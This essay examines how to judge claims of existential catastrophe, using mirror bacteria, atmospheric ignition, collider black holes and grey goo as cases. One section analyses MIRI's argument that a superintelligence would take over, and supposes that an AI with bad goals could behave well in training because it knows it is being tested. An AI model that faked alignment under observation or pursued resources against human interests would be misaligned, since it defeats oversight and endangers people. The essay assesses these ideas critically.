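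Public bodies have reached different conclusions. A UNESCO bioethics committee called in July 2025 for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. CISAC's *The Possible Peril of Engineered ‘Mirror Life’* reports that the Congressional Research Service reviewed the scientists' recommendation without endorsing it. According to Smithsonian magazine (2025), John Glass, one of the *Science* authors, told Nature that "pretty much everybody agrees" that mirror life would be a bad thing. He may be right that people agree it shouldn't be made, but they still disagree about how likely it would be to cause a catastrophe.

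The published evidence supports the claim that mirror bacteria might cause a catastrophe if someone built them, but not the claim that they would.

### A more confident yes: superintelligent AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of AI, gives a much more confident answer about superintelligence in *The Problem* (2025). Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares made the same case that year in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four main premises:

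- **AI will not stop at human ability.** Computers can be faster and larger than brains, and people can copy what runs on them.
- **A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.** Companies want systems that can finish long and difficult projects, which means overcoming obstacles on the way to a result.
- **The goals will very likely be wrong.** Developers train these systems rather than designing them piece by piece, and training rewards good behaviour without settling what goals lie behind it.
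- **A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.** Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, and humans use resources and may interfere.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone will die. MIRI adds that an aggressive enough policy response could still prevent this.

The premise about wrong goals is the weakest, because "wrong" has to mean the same thing there as in the premise about lethality. If it means that the goals differ in some way from what the developers intended, the premise is very likely true of any complicated system, but some of those differences would be harmless. A system that cared a little too much about politeness would have wrong goals in this sense but would not threaten human survival. If "wrong" means that the system gives human survival no weight,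 the danger is obvious, but MIRI then has to show that training will probably produce such goals.

Its defenders reply that small differences become large when something very powerful acts on them. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another. But natural selection had no foresight and nobody checked its results, whereas developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again.

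Some people also argue that there are many more bad goals than good ones, so training will probably produce a bad one. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope point out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, always fail on new data, since most of the possible networks that fit the training examples would fail. In practice many succeed, because training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random. This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that a system much more capable than its developers would have good goals. A system with bad goals might behave well in training because it understood it was being tested, and it would later have options it never had in training.

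The premise is therefore plausible but unproven, and Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than is justified. Even if each of the four premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 66 per cent. That would be an appalling risk, but much less certain than "everyone dies". The argument also covers only one route to disaster, so rejecting it does not rule out others. Nielsen thinks many people find an AI takeover implausible and wrongly conclude that superintelligence poses no existential risk, when humans could use it to find and build catastrophic weapons.

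### Why neither side can prove its case

Nielsen has identified three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue well about existential risk from superintelligence. He thinks they hinder both sides, whether or not the danger is real.

One difficulty in testing this case is that proving a danger can create it, as publishing instructions for a cheap antimatter bomb would. Nielsen compares working on such a proof to being asked by your boss to explain why you should be fired, a task you have good reason to do badly. An AI investor complained to him that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things would go wrong. Nielsen understood the frustration but thought the vagueness worth preserving. The vagueness also makes it harder for sceptics to respond, because they can't refute a method that nobody will show them. If they publish a refutation of one step, they may reveal that the other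 steps work.

A good warning may prevent the disaster it predicts. Nielsen notes that renewable energy use has recently grown by about 15 per cent a year, against a few per cent at most for fossil fuels, partly because people fear climate change. If the disaster then doesn't happen, sceptics may take this as proof that the warning was wrong. Conversely, if a sceptic persuades everyone that a danger is negligible, people may abandon the precautions that kept it small. What happens afterwards is therefore poor evidence of who had the better argument.

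The last is that people can't describe in detail a plan that takes superhuman intelligence to devise. Nielsen borrows the novelist Vernor Vinge's image of "an opaque wall across the future". So sceptics could refute every route anyone has proposed without ruling out those that only a superintelligence would find. They can still appeal to limits that apply to any intelligence. Even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or write a program that works out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running.

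Because neither side can produce a decisive argument, Nielsen thinks people fall back on "vibe and tribe".

These difficulties mostly don't apply to mirror bacteria. Nobody can build them yet, so the scientists could publish a long analysis without giving anyone a usable weapon. Ordinary experts can check the predicted harm because it depends on immunity and ecology, not on the plans of a superior mind. But the warning may have changed the outcome. Two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. If nobody ever creates it, nobody will find out whether the fears were justified.

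### Memorable arguments and vague ones

Sceptics sometimes complain that people hear alarming arguments because they are memorable, whether or not they are sound. This is partly right. Suppose people devise 1,000 frightening arguments and repeat the 100 most frightening. In a safe world all 1,000 are unsound, and in a dangerous world 50 are sound. A listener hears 100 arguments in either world, so they can't tell which world they are in from the number of arguments in circulation. Nielsen makes a related point about science fiction, where faster-than-light travel can seem plausible although it would cause severe problems in the real universe.

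But this only affects how much weight an argument deserves before anyone has checked it. Whether immune cells respond weakly to mirror proteins doesn't depend on how many people enjoy the story. Selection can still distort an argument that people have checked, because they tend to pass on the frightening evidence and leave out the dull evidence against it. The remedy is to look for the evidence that was left out. Reassuring arguments need the same treatment, since people also like to repeat good news.

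Press coverage of mirror bacteria shows this kind of distortion. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species, but The Scientist's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, went much further. McCarty and Moorhouse were more careful in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, telling readers that the risks were uncertain. The original warning is harder to dismiss as a good story, because some of its authors gave up a research goal of their own. One author told Stanford University (2024) he worried the report would add to people's fear of biotechnology. Still, the 38 authors are a selected group, since a scientist who found the analysis unconvincing would probably not have signed it.

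Vague arguments are also hard to judge, because the author may be leaving out something dangerous or may have nothing to add. One test is whether the missing part would help someone cause the harm. A biologist who explains why a pathogen would evade immunity but withholds how to make it is being prudent, particularly if other specialists can examine the details in confidence. If the biologist can't say why the pathogen would spread, or what evidence would show that it wouldn't, the argument has a gap.

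MIRI's argument is vague in both ways. It doesn't say exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, which is excusable, just as a weak chess player can't be expected to predict a champion's winning moves. It also doesn't fully explain why training would produce goals that leave no room for human survival. Neither secrecy nor the limits of human intelligence excuses that omission, because the explanation wouldn't help anyone build a weapon and doesn't depend on guessing the plans of a superior mind.

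## Testing calculations that rule a catastrophe out

A sceptic needs their own argument that the answer is no, because finding a gap in the argument for yes doesn't show that. The most convincing kind is a physical bound. The sceptic gives every uncertain quantity the most dangerous value anyone could reasonably believe, and calculates that the disaster still doesn't happen. Physicists have made such arguments about nuclear explosions and particle colliders. Both conclusions have held up, but the argument about colliders needed several repairs, one of them after a collider had been running for five years.

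### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, Teller feared that an atomic bomb might start nuclear fusion in the air, not ordinary burning. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged, but in extremely hot air they would collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this very unlikely. But as Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), physicists could not call it impossible before they exploded the first bomb in July 1945, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

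A year later Teller, his student Emil Konopinski and a technician, Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument against ignition in a secret report. Fusion in air, like a fire, keeps going only if it produces heat at least as fast as it loses it. The three men therefore compared the energy that fusing nuclei release with the energy that escapes as X-rays. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays when nearby charges deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they leave the hot region without warming it.

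They deliberately exaggerated the energy released. They assumed that every reaction yielded 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), as much as the most dangerous reaction they considered, and that nuclei fused whenever they met with enough energy to overcome their repulsion. Even so, the energy losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. They wrote in their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

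The safety factor is the ratio of energy losses to energy gains. It is in the thousands at lower temperatures but falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of only about 1.6 at about 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). That margin is uncomfortably small when the survival of life on Earth depends on it, because if nitrogen fused twice as readily as assumed, the gains at that temperature would exceed the losses.

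However, no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Fast particles would escape from a small ball of hot air with their energy, so the ball would need a radius of about 57 metres. By a rough calculation, heating the nuclei in such a ball to 10 MeV would take as much energy as a million bombs like the first one, and the three men expected at most one per cent of a bomb's energy to be available for this heating. They also found that hot electrons would lose energy to the light passing among them, which would stop the reaction from spreading more than a few hundred metres.

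They still saw a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" could sustain itself. Even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres, they wrote, might contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They wanted further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a more general worry, and wrote to Bethe in 1946 that not even the best minds have enough imagination to foresee what might happen far outside known territory. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March, Bethe (1946) argued that the bomb tests stayed within known territory. The air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, and at that temperature nuclei have less energy than those physicists normally use in laboratories. He added that the centres of stars are at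 about 20 million degrees and contain all the elements common in air and water, yet their nuclear fuel lasts for millions or billions of years. Bethe treated the stars only as supplementary evidence, because our knowledge of the temperatures inside them is itself partly theoretical. He wanted a new calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb.

Experiments later supplied much of what was missing. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. The experimenters weren't told the purpose of the measurements. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the experimenters found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

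In 1975, after a professor had revived the fear in the Bulletin, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory reported a new check in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The check was a simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air, which assumed that nitrogen fused five times as readily as the size of its nuclei would suggest. The fusion stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. Batzel added that, at any plausible temperature, energy losses would exceed gains even if nitrogen were many times as reactive as the best nuclear fuel known. This is more reassuring than a margin of 1.6, because it hardly depends on how accurately anyone has measured nitrogen's reactivity. A weapons laboratory had an obvious interest in the answer, but other physicists can check the calculation.

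Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later calculated what it would take for a fusion reaction to spread through the oceans. They found that seawater would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and that a bomb of 20 million megatons would have to ignite it. The largest bomb ever exploded released 50 megatons. Conditions like these make a bound easier to trust because anyone can see how far the real world is from meeting them.

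### What a collider might make

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three things people have feared a collider might make. The first is a bubble of "true vacuum". Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a collision tipped a tiny region into a lower state, the change would spread at the speed of light and leave behind a universe in which life seems impossible. The second is a strangelet, a clump of matter that contains a kind of quark ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets were stable, negatively charged and reactive enough, one might convert the whole planet into strange matter. The third is a black hole that swallows the Earth.

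The usual reply is the cosmic-ray argument, which the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used in 1983 against the fear of vacuum decay. Particles from space have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with much more energy than any machine can give them. The Moon has survived these collisions, so they are presumably harmless.

This version is flawed because the Moon's survival is good evidence about fast strangelets but not about slow ones. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever they produce keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon before reacting with anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a strangelet made there might be slow enough to stay in the Earth and grow.

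In 1999 Arnon Dar and colleagues repaired the argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets that these collisions made, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy stars, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar and colleagues concluded that the probability of making a dangerous strangelet was less than two in a billion for each year RHIC ran. Brookhaven's safety case relied heavily on this analysis.

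With 6.5 billion people then alive, even a two-in-a-billion chance per year of killing everyone means 13 expected deaths a year. That is an average over many imaginary years, in nearly all of which nobody would die from this cause. The figure is only an upper limit, since the true probability could be far smaller or zero, but the limit alone doesn't show that the risk is trivial.

The physicist Adrian Kent criticised these assessments in 2004. He found mistakes in how different versions of the strangelet paper, and Brookhaven's own report, stated the probabilities. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that these may have been only typesetting errors, but people who read the safety case were still given wrong numbers.

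### Why survival is weak evidence

In 2005, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a more serious flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are safe, but nobody could have observed anything else, because there would be no observers if the Earth had been destroyed.

Imagine two universes that each start with a million planets that could support intelligent life. In one, collisions are harmless and all the planets survive. In the other, collisions destroy all but ten. The inhabitants of those ten find that nothing has ever destroyed their planet, just as people in the safe universe do, so they can't tell from their survival which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record.

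To correct for it, Tegmark and Bostrom needed evidence that would look different to survivors in the two universes, and they used the date the Earth formed. If vacuum decay destroyed half of the remaining habitable regions every 500 million years, a planet that formed three billion years later than another would be 64 times less likely to last long enough for anyone to evolve on it. Most observers would therefore live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, which would be surprising if such disasters were common but not if they were rare.

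Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, far below the earlier limit of two in a billion, so the flaw in the old argument doesn't seem to have hidden a real danger. Their correction also has weak points, since it depends on a complicated model of when planets formed, on reasoning about what a typical observer should expect to see, and on the rest of Brookhaven's analysis. Brookhaven's collider, RHIC, had already been running for five years when they found the flaw.

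Some astronomical evidence avoids the selection effect. Our existence doesn't depend on any particular distant star, so if something were destroying such stars one by one, we could notice that they were missing. Distant stars are therefore much better evidence than Earth about strangelets and black holes. Vacuum decay is an exception because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and kill any observers before they could see it.

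### Black holes and dense stars

The argument that colliders could not make a dangerous black hole changed several times. Johnson (2017) recounts this from a lawyer's point of view in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, would have enough. In 2003 a CERN group replied that any black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists had predicted but never observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether it happens. CERN then commissioned more work, and in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a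 much longer argument.

The argument that collider black holes are safe has layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly. Second, if black holes don't decay, they should also be unable to lose an electric charge. A charged black hole interacts strongly with the matter around it, so the Earth would stop even the fast ones that cosmic rays make, and those would already have had plenty of time to do harm. For collider black holes to be dangerous when natural ones are not, they would have to be stable and also lose their charge quickly, a combination that known physics makes unlikely.

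The last layer covers black holes that turn out to be stable and neutral. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast one would grow inside the Earth. The rate depends on whether space has small extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at short distances. If these dimensions affect gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth would otherwise last.

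If a black hole could grow faster than that, the argument relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. They are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray. Once trapped, the black hole would consume the star in far less time than such stars are observed to last. Astronomers see many old white dwarfs, so such black holes either don't form or don't grow that quickly. This solves the problem of slow products, because a dense star would stop a natural black hole, and a collider might likewise leave an artificial one at rest. It also largely avoids the selection effect, since human survival doesn't depend on white dwarfs.

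Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger could not be excluded. According to Johnson, Giddings and Mangano answered some of Plaga's points but not all. Because physicists kept changing their reasons but not their verdict, Johnson suspects that they may have started from the conclusion. He quotes John Ellis, a leading CERN theorist, who called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". A few opponents went to court over their fears.

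The suspicion is reasonable and a good reason to check the argument closely, but the 2008 version is better than the earlier ones. Those depended on theories about what a collider could make or how black holes behave, while the last layer of the 2008 argument depends on observations of stars, which people outside CERN can check. Johnson himself says this history doesn't mean the LHC is dangerous.

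### Ice-9 and what nature hasn't tried

The cosmic-ray argument is strong because collisions like those in a collider already happen in nature, more violently and much more often. It does not support the general rule that any possible catastrophe would already have happened naturally, though people sometimes stretch it that far. Ice-9, Vonnegut's fictional ice that freezes oceans, illustrates the flaw in that rule.

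The fact that the oceans have been liquid for billions of years doesn't rule out Ice-9, because its smallest seed might be very unlikely to form by chance. Suppose the seed consists of 100 water molecules, each of which has to point in one particular direction out of ten. Only one of the 10^100 possible arrangements then works. The oceans contain about 5 × 10^46 molecules. If each of them formed a new arrangement with its neighbours a trillion times a second for four billion years, there would be about 10^76 arrangements in total, and the chance that any of these was the seed would be about one in 10^24. A chemist who understood the structure could ignore nearly all the possible arrangements and try to build the right one.

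Real water molecules tend to settle into low-energy arrangements rather than random ones, which can make a crystal far easier to form than this calculation suggests. The calculation is therefore no evidence that anything like Ice-9 exists. It shows only that liquid oceans rule out a seed that forms easily by chance, but not one that somebody would have to design.

A better question is whether the same thing has already happened in nature, with no differences that matter. Stars are a good comparison for fusion in air because they contain nitrogen, are hotter than the air around a bomb and have had billions of years to react. Cosmic rays match a collider in energy, but what they produce moves at a different speed, so the argument had to be repaired. There is no natural comparison for mirror bacteria, which evolution could not have produced. There is hardly any for the thousand-particle arrangements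 that Nielsen asked his oracle about, because so many are possible that only a tiny fraction can have occurred in nature.

### How far to trust a very small number

Even a good bound is the work of people who make mistakes. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, that is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and use a standard rule of probability:

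P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The probability of catastrophe is the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, P(X|A), multiplied by the chance that it is sound, P(A). The second is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. A report supplies only P(X|A). It can't supply the rest, because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

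In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The first half adds one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

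A second argument can bring the figure down again. If it is as reliable as the first and completely independent of it, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe still has a probability of one in a thousand in that case, the possibility of error adds only one in a billion to the reported one in a billion, for a total of about two in a billion.

Independence does most of the work here. If both arguments rely on one assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, they will fail together at least that often, and the total goes back up to about one in ten million:

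| What supports the reported figure | Chance that all of it is flawed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that cannot be wrong | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| Two arguments that share a doubtful assumption | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

An error rate of one in a thousand papers may be too low. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database, but one group of researchers estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the rate of serious error is probably higher than that, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

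The other number in the formula, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate and matters just as much. It is roughly the probability you would have given the catastrophe without seeing the argument. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example would be only two in a billion, even with a single argument. So a possible mistake in a safety report is alarming only if there is some other reason to take the danger seriously.

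Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. Suppose people would accept 1,000 expected deaths in order to run it. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second half of the formula must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument, and concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety.

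They were right that nobody had justified the figure. But a black hole could destroy the Earth only if all three of Giddings and Mangano's layers failed. The real disagreement is over how independent those layers are. If Hawking radiation didn't exist, for example, the evidence from white dwarfs would be unaffected, but a deep mistake about gravity could undermine both layers.

### Theory, model and calculation

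To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. When astronomers work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is their general account of gravity. The model describes the particular case, including the asteroid's position and speed and which other planets to include. The calculations turn the model into a probability. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is not quite right but predicts the paths of most asteroids well.

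The chance that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the chance that the calculations are correct. If these were 99.9, 99 and 99 per cent, the argument would still have about a 2 per cent chance of being flawed.

Each part has failed in the past. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the Earth. That was a failure of theory, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

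The predicted yield of the Castle Bravo test was wrong because the model behind it was incomplete. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands that its designers expected to release between 4 and 8 megatons, but it released 15. The designers were experts who understood the relevant physics and knew that lives depended on the answer, but they had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

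The mistake is a useful test of the same laboratory's earlier calculation about the atmosphere. Castle Bravo released two to four times as much energy as predicted. An error of that size in the 1946 report would have eliminated the margin of 1.6. The conclusion would still have held, because the error would have made almost no difference to the other obstacle, the need for the energy of a million bombs. One way to judge a bound is therefore to compare the largest error that would leave its conclusion intact with errors that good scientists have actually made.

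Long arguments also give ordinary slips more chances to occur. Studies in hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to be accurate, found that they gave the wrong dose about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues expect people who estimate risks to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude. The strangelet paper needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the probability of catastrophe that the paper reported.

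### Does the formula lead to endless doubt?

One objection is that every argument might be flawed, including any new argument offered in support of the first, so no amount of evidence could ever show that anything is safe. Ord and colleagues agree that the doubt never quite disappears, but reply that independent arguments reduce it. It only has to become small compared with what is at stake.

If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, nearly any mistake that matters will have made the estimate too low, because the true probability could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Another objection, that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it, would be right for a reported probability of 50 per cent but not for one this small.

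A harder objection is that the formula seems to forbid everything. Nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and the stakes would be as high as for a collider. Ord and colleagues answer that we know of no plausible way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and that not dropping one is just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out.

This answer works for pencils, but it depends heavily on what counts as a plausible mechanism. People can invent a mechanism for almost any activity, and we can't use the formula to decide which ones to take seriously. Strangelets and black holes deserved to be taken more seriously than most, because physicists had worked out theories in which they could exist and be dangerous. A mechanism that somebody has merely described, and that conflicts with well-tested physics, should get a probability far below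 one in a thousand, even if the safety argument against it turns out to be flawed.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

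The practical remedy is to look for mistakes in ways that don't depend on the people who made the first estimate. Other scientists can repeat the calculations or try to reach the same result from a different theory. If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, they can compare those predictions with what happens. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting up two teams that criticise each other's work over several rounds. One tries to estimate the risk objectively, and the other does its best to show that the danger is real. At Brookhaven, a team trying to show that the danger was real might have noticed the selection effect before the collider started.

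## Testing claims that it cannot be built or would be contained

Few people who say no have a calculation like the ones about igniting the atmosphere or creating black holes. Most say that nobody can build the technology, or that society would cope if somebody did. These answers are often right, but they are weaker than a physical bound because engineers may learn to build it and institutions may fail to cope.

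### Drexler, Smalley and the fingers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build objects by positioning molecules precisely so that they react. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build copies of itself. Drexler warned that such replicators might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, a scenario people call "grey goo".

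The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, said that Drexler's book had started him in nanotechnology, but he came to believe assemblers were physically impossible. He gave two objections in Scientific American in 2001. A reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need several fingers to control them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into such a small space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to one would not come off where the assembler needed to put it. He wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers", in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

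In 2003, Drexler and Smalley debated this in four letters, which Baum introduced in Chemical & Engineering News (*Nanotechnology*, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed that assemblers use fingers to hold individual atoms. They would position whole reactive molecules, whose bonds already hold their atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry in this way. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could work, but argued that enzymes need water, so a machine with the same limitation could not make anything unstable in water. He added that biology has never produced steel or a crystal of silicon.

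Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a solvent and random motion, would bring molecules together. The molecules would meet only at the chosen spot, so most unwanted reactions would never start. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer would choose other molecules or conditions. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the one you wanted. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

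Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a machine that Drexler wasn't proposing. His claim about water was also too strong, since chemists make silicon and many other materials without it. In a 2004 letter, reported in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had not found one scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water, though Drexler was not a neutral judge of his critics. Smalley's last objection is better, because nobody had shown by experiment that the list of reliable reactions was long, and Drexler could offer only calculations. But Smalley went too far when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed the idea could not work.

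Smalley and Drexler both had a stake in the dispute, which is a reason to look for an opinion from someone with less at stake. According to Baum, Smalley believed that talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology, and he ended by accusing Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children". Drexler wanted a large engineering programme to build what he had been describing for two decades.

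### What the 2006 review could and could not predict

Congress asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules settle into a pattern without anyone placing them, was a feasible way to manufacture things. A National Research Council committee answered in the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006), and chose to consider more ambitious machines as well.

The committee found that self-assembly already works for materials and simple devices but has no way of correcting errors. If each part has a one in a million chance of being placed incorrectly, a device with 1,000 parts will almost always come out right, but only about one in 20,000 devices with ten million parts will be free of errors. Complicated products therefore need machinery that sorts parts or corrects mistakes.

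Machines like Drexler's would have to work very fast, with very few errors and nearly perfect energy efficiency. The committee noted that he had given technical arguments, based on accepted science, that they could. But experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas, and the tools needed to build the parts did not exist. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that people could calculate the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might reach, but could not reliably predict them. It recommended funding experiments to test the models.

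This amounts to withholding judgement. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy observed in a later review, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), that the committee had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as predictions. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, reporting that it found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that such machines were possible. But it had discussed the subject on only two pages of a long report, and seemed to be judging Drexler's early assemblers rather than his later factories.

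The physicist Philip Moriarty, a sceptic who moves atoms with microscopes, gave a more useful kind of no, because his claims can be checked against later progress. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he says that atomically precise manufacturing is probably feasible in principle, but only for a fairly narrow set of materials. The obstacles he lists are building larger objects, working fast enough to produce useful quantities, correcting errors, seeing what one is building, and mastering surface chemistry. On an optimistic view, he says, researchers might be able to build tiny three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, by a method that could not be scaled up.

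Progress was slow for some time. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the technology as still in its early stages and the literature as dominated by older, speculative papers. In 2025 supporters published what the Nanofactory Collaboration calls the first comprehensive description of a route to a working nanofactory. Experiments by a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, followed. The article *Mechanosynthesis* reports that the company's researchers removed selected hydrogen and silicon atoms from a surface, deposited carbon fragments at chosen sites and formed bonds between carbon atoms by repeated mechanical operations.

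The 2026 results resolve only part of the debate about feasibility, although a notice for a conference, *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, claims in its biography of one of the company's scientists that they resolved it. Mechanical positioning can produce at least a few intended reactions, which is more than Smalley's comparison with love would suggest. But *Teaching Atoms to Bond* reports that most of the work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero, in an ultra-high vacuum and on a very clean silicon surface, and that practical manufacturing will need tools that work faster and on other surfaces. Nobody has built a machine that makes copies of itself in this way. It is still disputed how many reactions will work, how fast and with how many errors, and these are largely the quantities that the committee said in 2006 nobody could predict.

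### Would replicators eat the world?

A replicator might be possible but still unable to destroy the biosphere. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who favours building assemblers, estimated that a replicator would need at least 70 million atoms and about 100 seconds to copy itself (*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, 2000). If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of one such machine could consume all living matter in about two hours.

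Replicators would also need time to spread. Wind would take about a month to carry them across the Earth from a single place, though they would cover it in only 40 minutes if someone released them at a million places. A shortage of sulphur might make copying up to 41 times slower. Heat is the most important limit. Freitas assumed that the chemistry would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, which would warm the surroundings. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to finish, and he thought climate scientists would notice roughly that much warming at once. Faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

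These limits would give people warning of the replicators but would not stop them, and a warning is useful only if somebody has a defence ready. Freitas himself says that the most important limit is our determination and readiness to stop them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, his later book with Ralph Merkle, describes the defences as feasible but requiring significant effort to develop and deploy. So the paper doesn't show that grey goo is impossible, and it is reassuring only if people act in time.

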